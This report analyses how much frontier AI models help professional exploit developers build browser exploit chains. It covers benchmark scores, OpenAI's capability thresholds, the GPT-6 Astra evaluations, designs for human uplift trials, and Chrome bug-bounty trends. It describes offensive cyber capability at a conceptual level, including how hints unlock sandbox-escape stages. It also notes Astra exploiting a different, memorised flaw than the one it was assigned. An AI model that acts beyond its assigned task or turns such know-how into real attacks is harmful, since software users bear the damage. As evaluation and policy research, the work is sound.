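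Neither benchmark requires a full chain. ExploitBench runs V8 outside the browser, so even its top tier amounts to a renderer exploit. Each task also supplies the flaw, so the AI doesn't have to choose a target or find flaws that can be chained across processes. The experts at Hacktron, Calif and XBOW made some of their most important decisions in those steps. Lee and Brumley also leave out whether an exploit works on other versions and whether it is ready for use in a real attack.

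#### The scores

In May, Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks, or 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with the protections switched on. Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code without help. GPT-5.5 did this with only one, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, instead of the benchmark's standard software. Codex also cut the cost per attempt from $51 to $10. So A depends on the tools and budget a model is given, as well as on the model itself.

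Those scores are already out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* page, which collects published results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 78 percent. These percentages include partial credit, so they aren't the share of flaws each model fully exploited. On a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, Astra scored higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

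OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score is inflated, because the model may have seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. On these too, Astra achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws, results that contamination can't explain.

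### What a zero can hide

In ExploitBench's unaided runs, neither Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 nor Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran code through any of the 41 flaws, so a pass-or-fail test would give both of them zero. But Gemini built primitives inside the inner sandbox for 16 flaws, and Haiku built no primitives at all. A specialist who knows how to get out of that sandbox could start from Gemini's 16 results, while Haiku's work would have saved them very little effort.

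Opus 4.6 is an even better example, because someone did work with it. On ExploitGym, it exploited two of the 185 V8 flaws with protections off and none with them on. Yet in April, Pedhapati, working with the same model, exploited Chrome's engine and escaped its inner sandbox in a week. The comparison is unfair to the model working alone, since Hacktron spent $2,283 and could choose among many flaws, while an ExploitGym attempt cost about $22 and came with one. Still, anyone relying on the benchmark would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was almost no use against a protected V8.

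Some failures also look easy to fix. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early on ExploitGym because they concluded that a flaw couldn't be exploited. When they were wrong, one sentence from an expert might have been enough to make them continue. Wang and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers could turn partial attempts into working exploits.

ExploitGym also excludes some successes that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview fetched the secret in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, through a flaw other than the intended one. Excluding these results makes sense when testing a specific skill, but a team that wants a working exploit doesn't care which flaw it uses.

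### What a small hint is worth

Nobody has published a measurement of how much an expert's hints add to a model's exploit work. The closest is a second set of ExploitBench runs, in which the benchmark's software automatically sends the model messages that Lee and Brumley call nudges. These contain no technical advice. One asks the model to submit what it has if it hasn't done so for 50 turns. Another tells it to focus on its best prospect once three-quarters of the turns are gone. The last asks it to continue if it stops early.

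The number of flaws (out of 41) for which each model reached a given tier was:

| Model | Primitives inside the inner sandbox, unaided → nudged | Primitives outside it, unaided → nudged | Code execution, unaided → nudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
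| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With simple encouragement, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on nine more flaws but the top tier on no more. Gemini did much worse, partly because its nudged runs had about three times as many technical failures. Mythos Preview built more primitives outside the sandbox but finished fewer exploits. Perhaps the message about concentrating on the best prospect led it to stop at what it already had.

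The drop from 18 flaws when unaided to 16 when nudged may instead be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran code through 21 flaws across both sets of runs, so it must have succeeded on 13 in both sets, on five only when unaided, and on three only when nudged. That much variation is unsurprising with so few attempts at each flaw.

A hint from a person can supply a missing idea, which reminders to keep going evidently don't. After Calif got its exploit working in a stand-alone copy of V8, it left Claude to adapt the exploit to Chrome itself, where something the exploit relied on was no longer available. Claude didn't get past this obstacle until Calif gave its single hint, which was four words long. Claude then solved the problem immediately.

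On that step, A was zero for as long as Calif let Claude try, and T was one. Help with a single stage can also greatly raise the success rate for a whole chain. If a model succeeds at each of four stages with probability 0.9 and never at the fifth, it completes no chains, and a hint that always fixes the fifth stage raises its completion rate to 66 percent. Claude also got stuck when the work moved from the stand-alone engine to the browser, and both benchmarks stop before that point.

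This is one episode, and the people who gave the hint chose it. Hints can also do harm. In one ExploitBench run, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with the author of an earlier exploit for the same flaw. Both had dismissed it as too complex to work reliably. If either had been supervising, they might well have steered the model away from it, and T would have been lower than A.

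### How OpenAI words its thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. The wording determines whether OpenAI has to look for A or for T − H:

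| Threshold | What the model must do | Whose ability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example through automation | Mainly the model's |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits "without human intervention", or run new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model's alone |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known threats | Novices' |
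| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Experts', or the model's alone |
| AI research, High | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant | Professionals' |

OpenAI has already written a threshold for uplift to professionals. Its High level for AI research uses what the same researchers could do in 2024 as the baseline. It has no such threshold for exploit developers.

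OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity comes closest to covering experts assisted by AI. Its definition mentions automation only as an example of how a model could remove a bottleneck, so a model that removed one by making experts faster might also qualify. OpenAI later explained in a post that High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. For exploits, though, the post's criterion is whether the model can develop them itself.

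OpenAI's Critical threshold covers only what a model can do working alone. The exploits must also be "of all severity levels" and work in "many hardened real-world critical systems". XBOW finished its Chrome chain on 7 August with one main researcher and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company rated Sol High, not Critical. A skilled person with Sol could build a full chain in six days, but that doesn't count towards the Critical threshold.

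OpenAI could reasonably reply that it reserves Critical for threats with no precedent, that professionals were building full chains long before AI, and that High already requires safeguards against misuse. This is an adequate answer to one extra chain, but it is less convincing if models like Sol allow every capable team to build several a year, since the number of chains could grow enormously before any model met the Critical wording.

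### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It cited internal tests and expert assessments without describing them. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and two days later the system card gave the evidence in more detail.

Some of that evidence came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and similar tests. OpenAI also had Astra attack 22 pieces of software like those in its own systems, nearly all through flaws the software's makers didn't know about. Astra succeeded against ten and GPT-5.6 Sol against one.

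The strongest evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel. Astra received the source code, working copies of the software, common research tools and a goal, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours, it had a chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they told Astra to adapt the chain to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel attack, Astra went from an ordinary user account to control of the operating system within 12 hours.

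OpenAI describes the browser attack as a full chain, and announced it less than four weeks after XBOW finished its own. The attack was more clearly autonomous than Anthropic's Chrome chain from October, because OpenAI explains what its staff were allowed to do. They could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but couldn't give it knowledge or ideas or influence its research. Their one important contribution was noticing that the first target was too easy.

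OpenAI calls the supervisors "internal experts" and doesn't give their backgrounds. Some of them may well have been professional exploit developers, but they weren't there to use Astra, and none of the cybersecurity tests in the card's capability assessment measured people working with it. OpenAI points out that a human researcher normally directs this kind of work, suggests where to look and keeps the model out of dead ends. It deliberately removed that person to test for Critical, so the tests provide a lot of evidence about A but no direct evidence about T.

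An outside test by Irregular had less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges against real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found flaws in a widely used database and an up-to-date mobile device. It also exploited a browser's script engine, but the browser's sandbox was switched off. It solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty group and, according to Irregular, had no success against fully hardened targets.

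That appears to conflict with OpenAI's browser result, but the targets, time limits and computing budgets may all have differed, and OpenAI hasn't named the browser. The discrepancy still matters for the word "many" in the threshold, because OpenAI's published evidence of success against fully hardened targets consists of one browser and one operating system.

### Why test models alone?

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to test models alone, one of which is that it is cheap. The 123 unaided ExploitBench attempts with Mythos Preview cost about $25,000 in total, and those with GPT-5.5 cost about $6,300. No one is going to pay teams of specialists to spend months building the same chain with and without each new model.

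Autonomous tests are also repeatable. Lee and Brumley fixed every component of their test machines to a particular date, so a model released next year can be tested against exactly the same version of V8. They limit turns because a time limit would penalise models with slow servers and a spending limit would penalise expensive ones. Human experts can't repeat a test under the same conditions, because once they have exploited a flaw, they know how to do it. OpenAI argued in its framework that frequent releases require tests that scale, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

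The most important argument is that a high A (AI working alone) already implies uplift wherever H (experts without AI) is low. Astra built its browser chain in 41 hours. By the old estimates, H is close to zero for experts given a week to do the same task. An expert with full access to Astra could type in the same goal and wait. No trial with human participants is needed to show that this expert has gained something, though one success doesn't establish how often it would work. This reasoning doesn't settle the question for a weak model, because a low A is compatible with anything from no uplift to a great deal.

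### Which test would raise the alarm first?

If an expert fixes half of the model's failures in the same five-stage chain, and the warning threshold is a full chain in a quarter of attempts, the team reaches that threshold when the model's chance of success at each stage is 0.52, compared with 0.76 for the model alone. If models improved by five percentage points per stage each month, a test of teams would give about five months' more warning than a test of the model alone.

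The team's lead over the model alone grows when the model is much better at some stages than others. If the model's chance of success is 0.9 at four stages and 0.1 at the fifth, the team already completes about 45 percent of chains, which is above the alarm threshold. The model alone doesn't reach that threshold until its chance at the hard stage rises to 0.38. Opus 4.6 may have been in roughly this position in April, at least for exploits of Chrome's engine.

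But these are only the dates on which a test could raise the alarm. If a study with professionals takes six months to organise and run, its five-month lead will be gone before the results arrive. An autonomous test can start as soon as a model is ready, and OpenAI took only 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to its verdict on Astra. So an autonomous test can easily produce a warning first, even though it doesn't measure what professionals can do with AI assistance.

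Graded benchmarks can allow for expert help. A developer could set its warning threshold at ExploitBench's third tier instead of its fifth, assuming that an expert can finish what the model starts. In May, that threshold would have flagged GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and others, none of which achieved code execution in the unaided tests. It would also have raised some false alarms, because an expert can't always use a primitive inside the sandbox.

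Autonomous tests would show progress first on tasks that experts already do well, even with no delay. If experts succeed 95 percent of the time without AI, a test of teams can show an improvement of at most five points, even if the model has gone from always failing to always succeeding. That change would hardly matter to those experts, but it would matter a great deal to people who couldn't do the task before and to anyone who can pay for a thousand copies of the model.

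## How to measure what AI adds to professional exploit developers

Uplift for a professional is what that person achieves with a model minus what they achieve without it, or T − H. Measuring it requires a definition of "achieve". A model might help a team do work it could already do faster, attack products it used to leave alone, or write more reliable exploits. A study that measures only one of these can miss the others.

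### Six outcomes

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a fixed milestone | Working hours until an exploit passes a test set in advance | Attempts that never get there |
| Share of tasks finished | Successes within a deadline, divided by attempts | Whether success came on the first day or the last |
| Range of targets | Number of different products or components in which a person reaches the milestone | Gains within the person's own speciality |
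| Reliability | Share of repeated runs in which the finished exploit works, across versions and devices | How long the tuning took |
| Cost | Pay, equipment and computing per success, including failed attempts | Delays |
| Chains per team-year | Working full chains, divided by the number of teams and years | Which part of the work got faster |

AI can improve one outcome and worsen another. Suppose an expert who costs $6,000 a week needs ten weeks to develop an exploit, for a total of $60,000. With a model, the expert needs only four weeks but spends $40,000 on computing. The exploit is ready six weeks sooner but costs $4,000 more. A government with a deadline would consider that a large gain, while a researcher who lives on bounties might not.

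Range matters most for people like Calif's Quang Luong, who had almost no browser experience. Luong might never have finished the task without AI, so it makes little sense to ask how much time AI saved.

Time is the most natural measure but the easiest to get wrong. A study that times only the people who finish can mislead, because AI may let people finish who would otherwise have failed. For example, a study might have two groups of ten. Without AI, two people finish, each in four hours. With AI, their two counterparts finish in two hours each, and four others who would have failed finish in seven. The average among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.3, so AI appears to slow people down even though it helped six of the ten. A better method counts everyone and treats an unfinished task as taking at least as long as the deadline.

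The number of exploit chains a team completes per year is the measure closest to what potential victims care about, but each chain takes so long that no trial could count many. If Heelan is right that computing will limit exploit development, reports of this measure also need to include the team's computing budget, because otherwise a team that spent ten times as much would look ten times as skilled.

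### A faster stage does not make the whole chain equally fast

Suppose an exploit chain takes 100 team-weeks, where a team-week is one week of work by one team. The split between stages below is invented because no public data set includes one, but the arithmetic is the same for any split.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Speed-up | Weeks with AI | Weeks if the escape is also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
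| Finding flaws | 35 | 5 times | 7 | 7 |
| Building primitives | 20 | 4 times | 5 | 5 |
| Escaping the sandbox | 25 | None | 25 | 12.5 |
| Making the chain reliable | 20 | 4 times | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 42 | 29.5 |

The team works four or five times as fast at three of the four stages but finishes the chain only 2.4 times as fast. The sandbox escape still takes 25 weeks, which used to be a quarter of the total time and is now 60 percent. Even if the other stages took no time, the team would finish the chain only four times as fast.

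The most valuable improvement is therefore often at the stage where AI has helped least. Doubling the speed of the escape saves 12.5 weeks and makes the whole chain 3.4 times as fast as it was without AI. Doubling the speed of flaw-finding again, from five times the unassisted speed to ten, saves only 3.5 weeks. Measuring flaw-finding alone could produce the more impressive number but little evidence about the supply of chains.

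The gain in calendar time can also differ. If separate groups work on the first three stages at once and then tune the result together, the chain takes 55 weeks without AI and 30 with it, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Annual output can rise by more than the speed-up per attempt if AI also helps the team finish projects it would have abandoned. Suppose the team works 50 weeks a year and failed attempts take as long as successful ones. With 100 weeks per attempt and half of the attempts successful, it produces a chain every four years. With 42 weeks per attempt and three-quarters successful, it produces about 0.9 a year, or 3.6 times as many.

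The same effect appears in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), which compares the times of an automated security agent and human experts on 54 hacking exercises. The agent was 774 times as fast at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and 938 times as fast at forensics. It was slower than the humans at binary exploitation, the category nearest to exploit development. Overall, the agent was only 11 times as fast because binary exploitation took up 88 percent of its time.

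These figures come from a company that sells the agent, and the human times look odd. The "very easy" exercises took people almost ten days in total and the "insane" ones about three hours, which suggests that the recorded times include periods when nobody was working. The agent also worked alone, so the figures don't measure how much AI helps a human developer.

A biology trial found a similar pattern in people. It gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. A researcher who helped run the trial with the group Active Site described it in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities.

 

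### Trials of security work

The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues is the largest security trial here, but its sponsor wanted to know about attackers below expert level. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The 2.2-fold and 1.4-fold speed-ups include only people who finished, so they have the problem described above.

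Its most useful finding for this question is that novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. A browser specialist needs no onboarding in Chrome, but an experienced developer moving from Linux to Chrome might. A trial should therefore test professionals both within and outside their speciality.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines a 24-hour university contest in which players attacked prepared targets to recover hidden pieces of text. The 17 challenges were new, and 41 of the 95 contestants took part in the study. They could use an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. Only three rated as experts, and 34 were undergraduates. No randomly chosen group worked without AI, so the study can't estimate how much AI helped.

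It does show that people assisted by a model can do worse than the model alone. Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same three models. The best agent ran for about four hours, cost under $100 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. The participants mostly handed whole challenges to the assistant, ran the commands it suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1 percent of its commands after review.

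So T can fall below A when people are slow to relay information between a model and a computer. Professionals would probably use better tools and judge the suggestions more critically, but experience with AI also mattered. Participants who had it succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27 percent for those who didn't. If a trial begins soon after exploit developers receive an unfamiliar tool, its results may reflect their inexperience with that tool.

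*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design to the one this question needs. Its participants were 24 self-described experts and 24 novices in reverse engineering. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty, with AI available for one chosen at random. They then explained in writing how to obtain a secret from each program, and two researchers independently scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

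AI nearly doubled the rate at which novices understood the programs, to about that of experts. Experts gained little, and false suggestions from the AI about vulnerabilities sometimes harmed their work. AI still made people up to 2.4 times as fast at assessing functions that implement well-known algorithms, another case where it helped much more with one part of a job than with the whole job.

This is evidence against the claim that experts gain most, but it is dated and narrow. The study ran in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could read code but not run it, and they didn't build exploits. Each program was expected to take an expert about an hour, while a browser chain used to take months.

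Its main measure, points per minute, would also be a poor fit for exploit work. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes scores 0.10 a minute, which beats the 0.08 of someone who solves the whole problem in 100 minutes, even though an exploit buyer would much prefer the complete solution.

### Trials of experienced software developers

No security trial described here followed professionals through long projects in their own speciality. METR came closer with ordinary programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one.

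Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

The slowdown result is out of date because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The error in their estimates is more relevant. These skilled developers had just done the work and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust any exploit team's recollection of how much time AI saved it.

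METR started a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they withheld tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true gain was probably larger, because AI would have helped most with the missing people and tasks.

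The two studies show that randomly assigning each person's tasks to be done with or without AI works with busy professionals, but stops working once they depend on AI. Their results can't be used to estimate how much AI helps exploit developers, whose tasks take longer and have a stricter test of success.

### A feasible trial

A trial of professional exploit developers could use flaws that vendors have already patched, in unpatched versions of browsers and operating systems. That limits the harm if an exploit leaks. The flaws should be recent enough that they aren't in the model's training data.

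Nobody could repeat full chains often enough to compare averages, so each task would cover part of a chain and last at most a week. One task might go from a known flaw to a primitive, another from control of the renderer to a sandbox escape, and a third from an unreliable exploit to one that works 95 times in 100. At least one task should require developers to choose which of many candidate flaws to combine, because the experts at Hacktron, Calif and XBOW contributed so much by making such choices.

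Each expert would do matched pairs of tasks, with AI allowed on one randomly chosen task in each pair and the order also randomized. Graded milestones, like those in ExploitBench, would record partial progress. Software could score most milestones, and human reviewers who don't know whether AI was used would judge the rest, such as whether another developer could maintain the exploit. Basque and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 98 percent of individual points, so this kind of scoring can be consistent.

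The experts assisted by AI would use a current model with its refusals switched off, because refusals meant that the RAND trial partly measured AI companies' policies rather than the models' usefulness. All the experts would work on machines with no internet connection, which would help keep the group without AI from using it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now contain AI and that people may use it after hours. The experts working without AI would need offline copies of the documentation they normally look up, and permission to bring their own tools.

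Researchers would have to reset every machine between attempts. When Sperisen and colleagues re-ran RAND's challenges, one model used progress that another had left behind.

Finally, the same model should attempt every task alone. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) makes a similar comparison in reverse engineering, between autonomous agents and people working on identical programs. With all three results on the same tasks, researchers could tell whether AI makes experts more productive or does their work for them.

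### How many tasks the trial needs

The required number depends mainly on how much task times vary. Researchers usually compare the logarithms of times, so that cutting two weeks to one counts the same as cutting two days to one. If *s* is the standard deviation of log time and *d* is the effect on log time, the number of tasks needed in each arm (with AI and without) is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

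The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A standard deviation of 0.7 means about two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice the typical time. Halving the time gives *d* = 0.69, and a 25 percent saving gives *d* = 0.29.

| Assumptions | Tasks per arm to detect halved time | Tasks per arm to detect a 25% saving |
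|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, 5% test | 16 | 93 |
| Standard deviation 0.7, 0.5% test | 28 | 158 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, 5% test | 33 | 190 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the stricter test for new causal claims. The 0.7 is a guess. Becker and colleagues' confidence interval implies about 0.6, after they adjusted for how hard developers expected each task to be. The wide spread of times in RAND's old records suggests that exploit work may vary more. A one-week limit would leave some tasks unfinished, which would also raise the number needed.

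#### Repeated tasks by the same person

The formula assumes that every task is independent. Tasks by the same person aren't, because a fast developer tends to be fast every time.

A study needs many more tasks if each person works either always with AI or always without it. Suppose each expert does eight tasks, and differences between people account for 30 percent of the variation in log time. The number of tasks must then rise by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.3, or 3.1. Detecting a 25 percent reduction in time would take about 288 tasks per arm, or 72 experts in total.

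Randomising each developer's tasks between working with AI and working without it cancels out stable differences between developers. This reduces the number of tasks needed from 93 per arm to about 65.

Experts may also differ in how much AI helps them, and giving the same people more tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty this creates. Suppose AI typically saves 25 percent of an expert's time, but the effect on log time varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. Most experts would then save between 0 and 44 percent. To estimate the average for experts in general, a trial with 20 people would need about 227 tasks, or 11 each. A trial with 12 people would need about 450, or 38 each, and with eight people no number of tasks would be enough.

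Large effects are much easier to detect. Under the same assumptions, if AI halved the time experts needed, a trial with ten experts doing four tasks each would have a better than 80 percent chance of detecting it. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, their combined 40 weeks of work would cost $240,000. The 20-person trial would cost about $1.4 million in pay alone. Active Site's biology trial cost $1.9 million, so a government or an AI company could afford even the larger trial.

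The smaller trial would give a rough answer. If it found that AI halved the time, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a 20 percent saving to a 69 percent saving. If it found a 25 percent saving, the interval would run from a 20 percent increase in time to a 53 percent saving, which wouldn't prove that AI doesn't help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work rather than seek statistical power. Such descriptions would help show why an expert got stuck or which suggestion saved a week. But the dispute over professionals is largely about how much AI helps them, which a detailed description of ten people can't settle.

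### What could go wrong

Few people can build full exploit chains, and most of them have employers who would be reluctant to lend them out. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The median sample in those studies was 110 participants. A study of browser specialists will be much smaller. It could also include experienced exploit developers from other fields if it reports their results separately.

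**Refusal to work without AI.** METR's experience shows how much a result can be distorted when developers refuse to work without AI. Suppose AI saves 80 percent of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10 percent on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 45 percent, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI barely helps with, the trial measures 10 percent. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the tasks themselves, but the keenest users of AI may still decline to take part. Higher pay and a short, intense trial would help. Researchers could also give the comparison group last year's model, which more people would accept, but the trial would then measure only the gain from the newer model.

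An expert who learns something from AI on one task can use it on the next, when AI is forbidden, which makes AI look less useful than it is. For example, once Claude had shown Calif's researchers the theorem that recovered their distorted data, they knew it and could use it without AI. Random ordering spreads the effects of ordinary practice evenly between tasks done with AI and tasks done without it, but doesn't remove this spillover. Using tasks from unrelated parts of a browser would reduce it, and researchers could check whether people who began with AI did unusually well afterwards.

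**New models.** Four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial. Using one version throughout a trial keeps the comparison consistent, but the result then applies to an old model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it after years of practice, and regretted that studies often confuse the two. The results without AI should stay valid for longer, so researchers could keep the tasks secret and reuse those results as the baseline when testing later models with comparable experts. This would cost much less than a new trial.

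**Secrecy.** The teams that matter most are the least likely to take part. Their private tools and stored primitives might reduce what AI adds or make its output more valuable, so researchers can't assume which way their absence biases the result. A government could run the trial among its own developers and contractors and publish only the ratio of times, which would reveal no techniques, but it might also publish nothing. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

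### Cheaper substitutes

Work diaries are the easiest way to find out how developers spend their time. If a few teams recorded their hours by stage, those figures could replace the invented split of 35, 20, 25 and 20 weeks. Developers should record the hours they worked, not the hours they think AI saved. Even hours worked are getting harder to record. Some of METR's developers did other work while an agent was running and couldn't say how long a task had taken. Software logs can help check the diaries. But a diary has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice or an easier target.

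Expert time estimates show how long a human would need for the tasks a model completes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study involving ten professional security experts. The study found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that would take an expert about three hours.

Turning that into uplift also requires assuming how long an expert takes to check the model's work. If the expert lets the model try first and needs half an hour to check the result, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours, a saving of a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, using the model saves no time. Estimates for whole chains, such as XBOW's, are weaker still because they are based on recollection.

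Bounty records include dates, prices and a vendor's confirmation that the exploit worked, so they are the best public check on whether a chain exists. They rarely show how many hours the chain took, how many attempts failed or what AI contributed. Rule changes also make it harder to compare records over time. Google introduced its current full-chain reward in April 2026, while models were improving quickly, so a later rise in submissions could have come from the new reward or from better models. The records also exclude chains that developers sell elsewhere.

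A retrospective audit can examine a single finished project in more depth. An outsider would read its model logs, code history and staff calendars to work out who did what. An audit of XBOW's work could establish how many people built its first chain, which could considerably narrow the wide range of possible speed-ups. It could also cover projects that the company abandoned, which blog posts leave out. Auditors could count the hours and failures directly, but they would still have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI.

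## What software vendors, exploit brokers and threat analysts report

Professional exploit teams rarely let anyone study them, but several kinds of outsider see part of their work. Software vendors see the exploits that people report for rewards. Brokers and spyware companies know who delivers chains and how often. Threat analysts catch some of the exploits that attackers use, and AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. All of these outsiders have commercial interests, and all miss most of the teams' work.

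### Google's bounties

AI quickly changed Google's bounty programme for Chrome. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team says that by March it had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports at 15 times their 2023 level. But these are reports of flaws, most of which never become part of an exploit chain.

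On 30 April, Google cut many of its Chrome rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base payment for a memory flaw became $500, with more for flaws that attackers could easily reach or exploit. It also reports that researchers complained some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous value. Google also phased out the bonuses it had introduced a year earlier for partial exploits, such as running code in the renderer. It said AI had made demonstrating these techniques almost routine, according to a quotation in Spanish in OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error*.

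Google kept its reward for a full chain at up to $250,000 and raised its top phone prize from $1 million to $1.5 million. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, the phone prize is for a full chain that compromises a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the victim and keeps its access afterwards.

Google therefore paid less for the stage that models had learned to do and the same or more for complete attacks. That fits the argument that models are better at some stages than others, and few organisations see as many exploits as Google does. But a buyer who wants to pay less has a reason to call the work routine. Google's own tools were also finding many flaws, which made outside reports less valuable to it, even those that were hard to produce. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* also quotes Google as saying that it kept changing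 its products to make full chains harder. If so, a chain could be worth the same price even if AI had helped people build it faster.

In October, Google raised many of the rewards again, a change that Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, describes as a partial reversal. The new rates, from Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026), also apply to reports that had been waiting for a decision since the April change:

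| What the researcher reports | Reward |
|---|---|
| A memory flaw, base rate | $2,000 |
| A flaw in V8's inner sandbox | $5,000 |
| A serious memory flaw in the renderer | Up to $8,000 |
| Controlled writing to memory in a more privileged process, starting from a web page | Up to $20,000 |
| A serious sandbox escape that doesn't involve a memory flaw | Up to $20,000 |

Someone who built a chain from a renderer flaw, an inner sandbox flaw and an escape would earn about $33,000 at these rates by reporting the parts separately. The full-chain reward is more than seven times that, so Google evidently still puts a high value on proof that somebody can join the parts.

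#### Four full chains in less than six months

OKDIARIO reports that the April rules limited the full-chain bonuses to four and that Google had awarded all of them by 16 October. Each was worth $250,000 if the chain worked from an ordinary web page, or $200,000 if it needed a special browser feature switched on.

XBOW received the first $250,000 award under those rules, for a chain it finished on 7 August. Unless Google had already paid one of the smaller bonuses, it awarded the other three within ten weeks of that date. The four awards are the best public sign so far that the supply of Chrome chains is growing, but they are weak evidence. Google already offered a full-chain reward before April, so the number of awards would have to be compared with earlier years, and some winners may have built their chains before the rules changed. The number also can't show whether the other three winners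 used AI, or whether a person or a model did most of the work.

More evidence may come from published security reports. The Chrome programme publishes its reports after a delay, and from 1 December 2026 Google will automatically do the same for reports to its main bounty programme that earn $10,000 or more. These reports would help most if researchers described their methods, as XBOW did.

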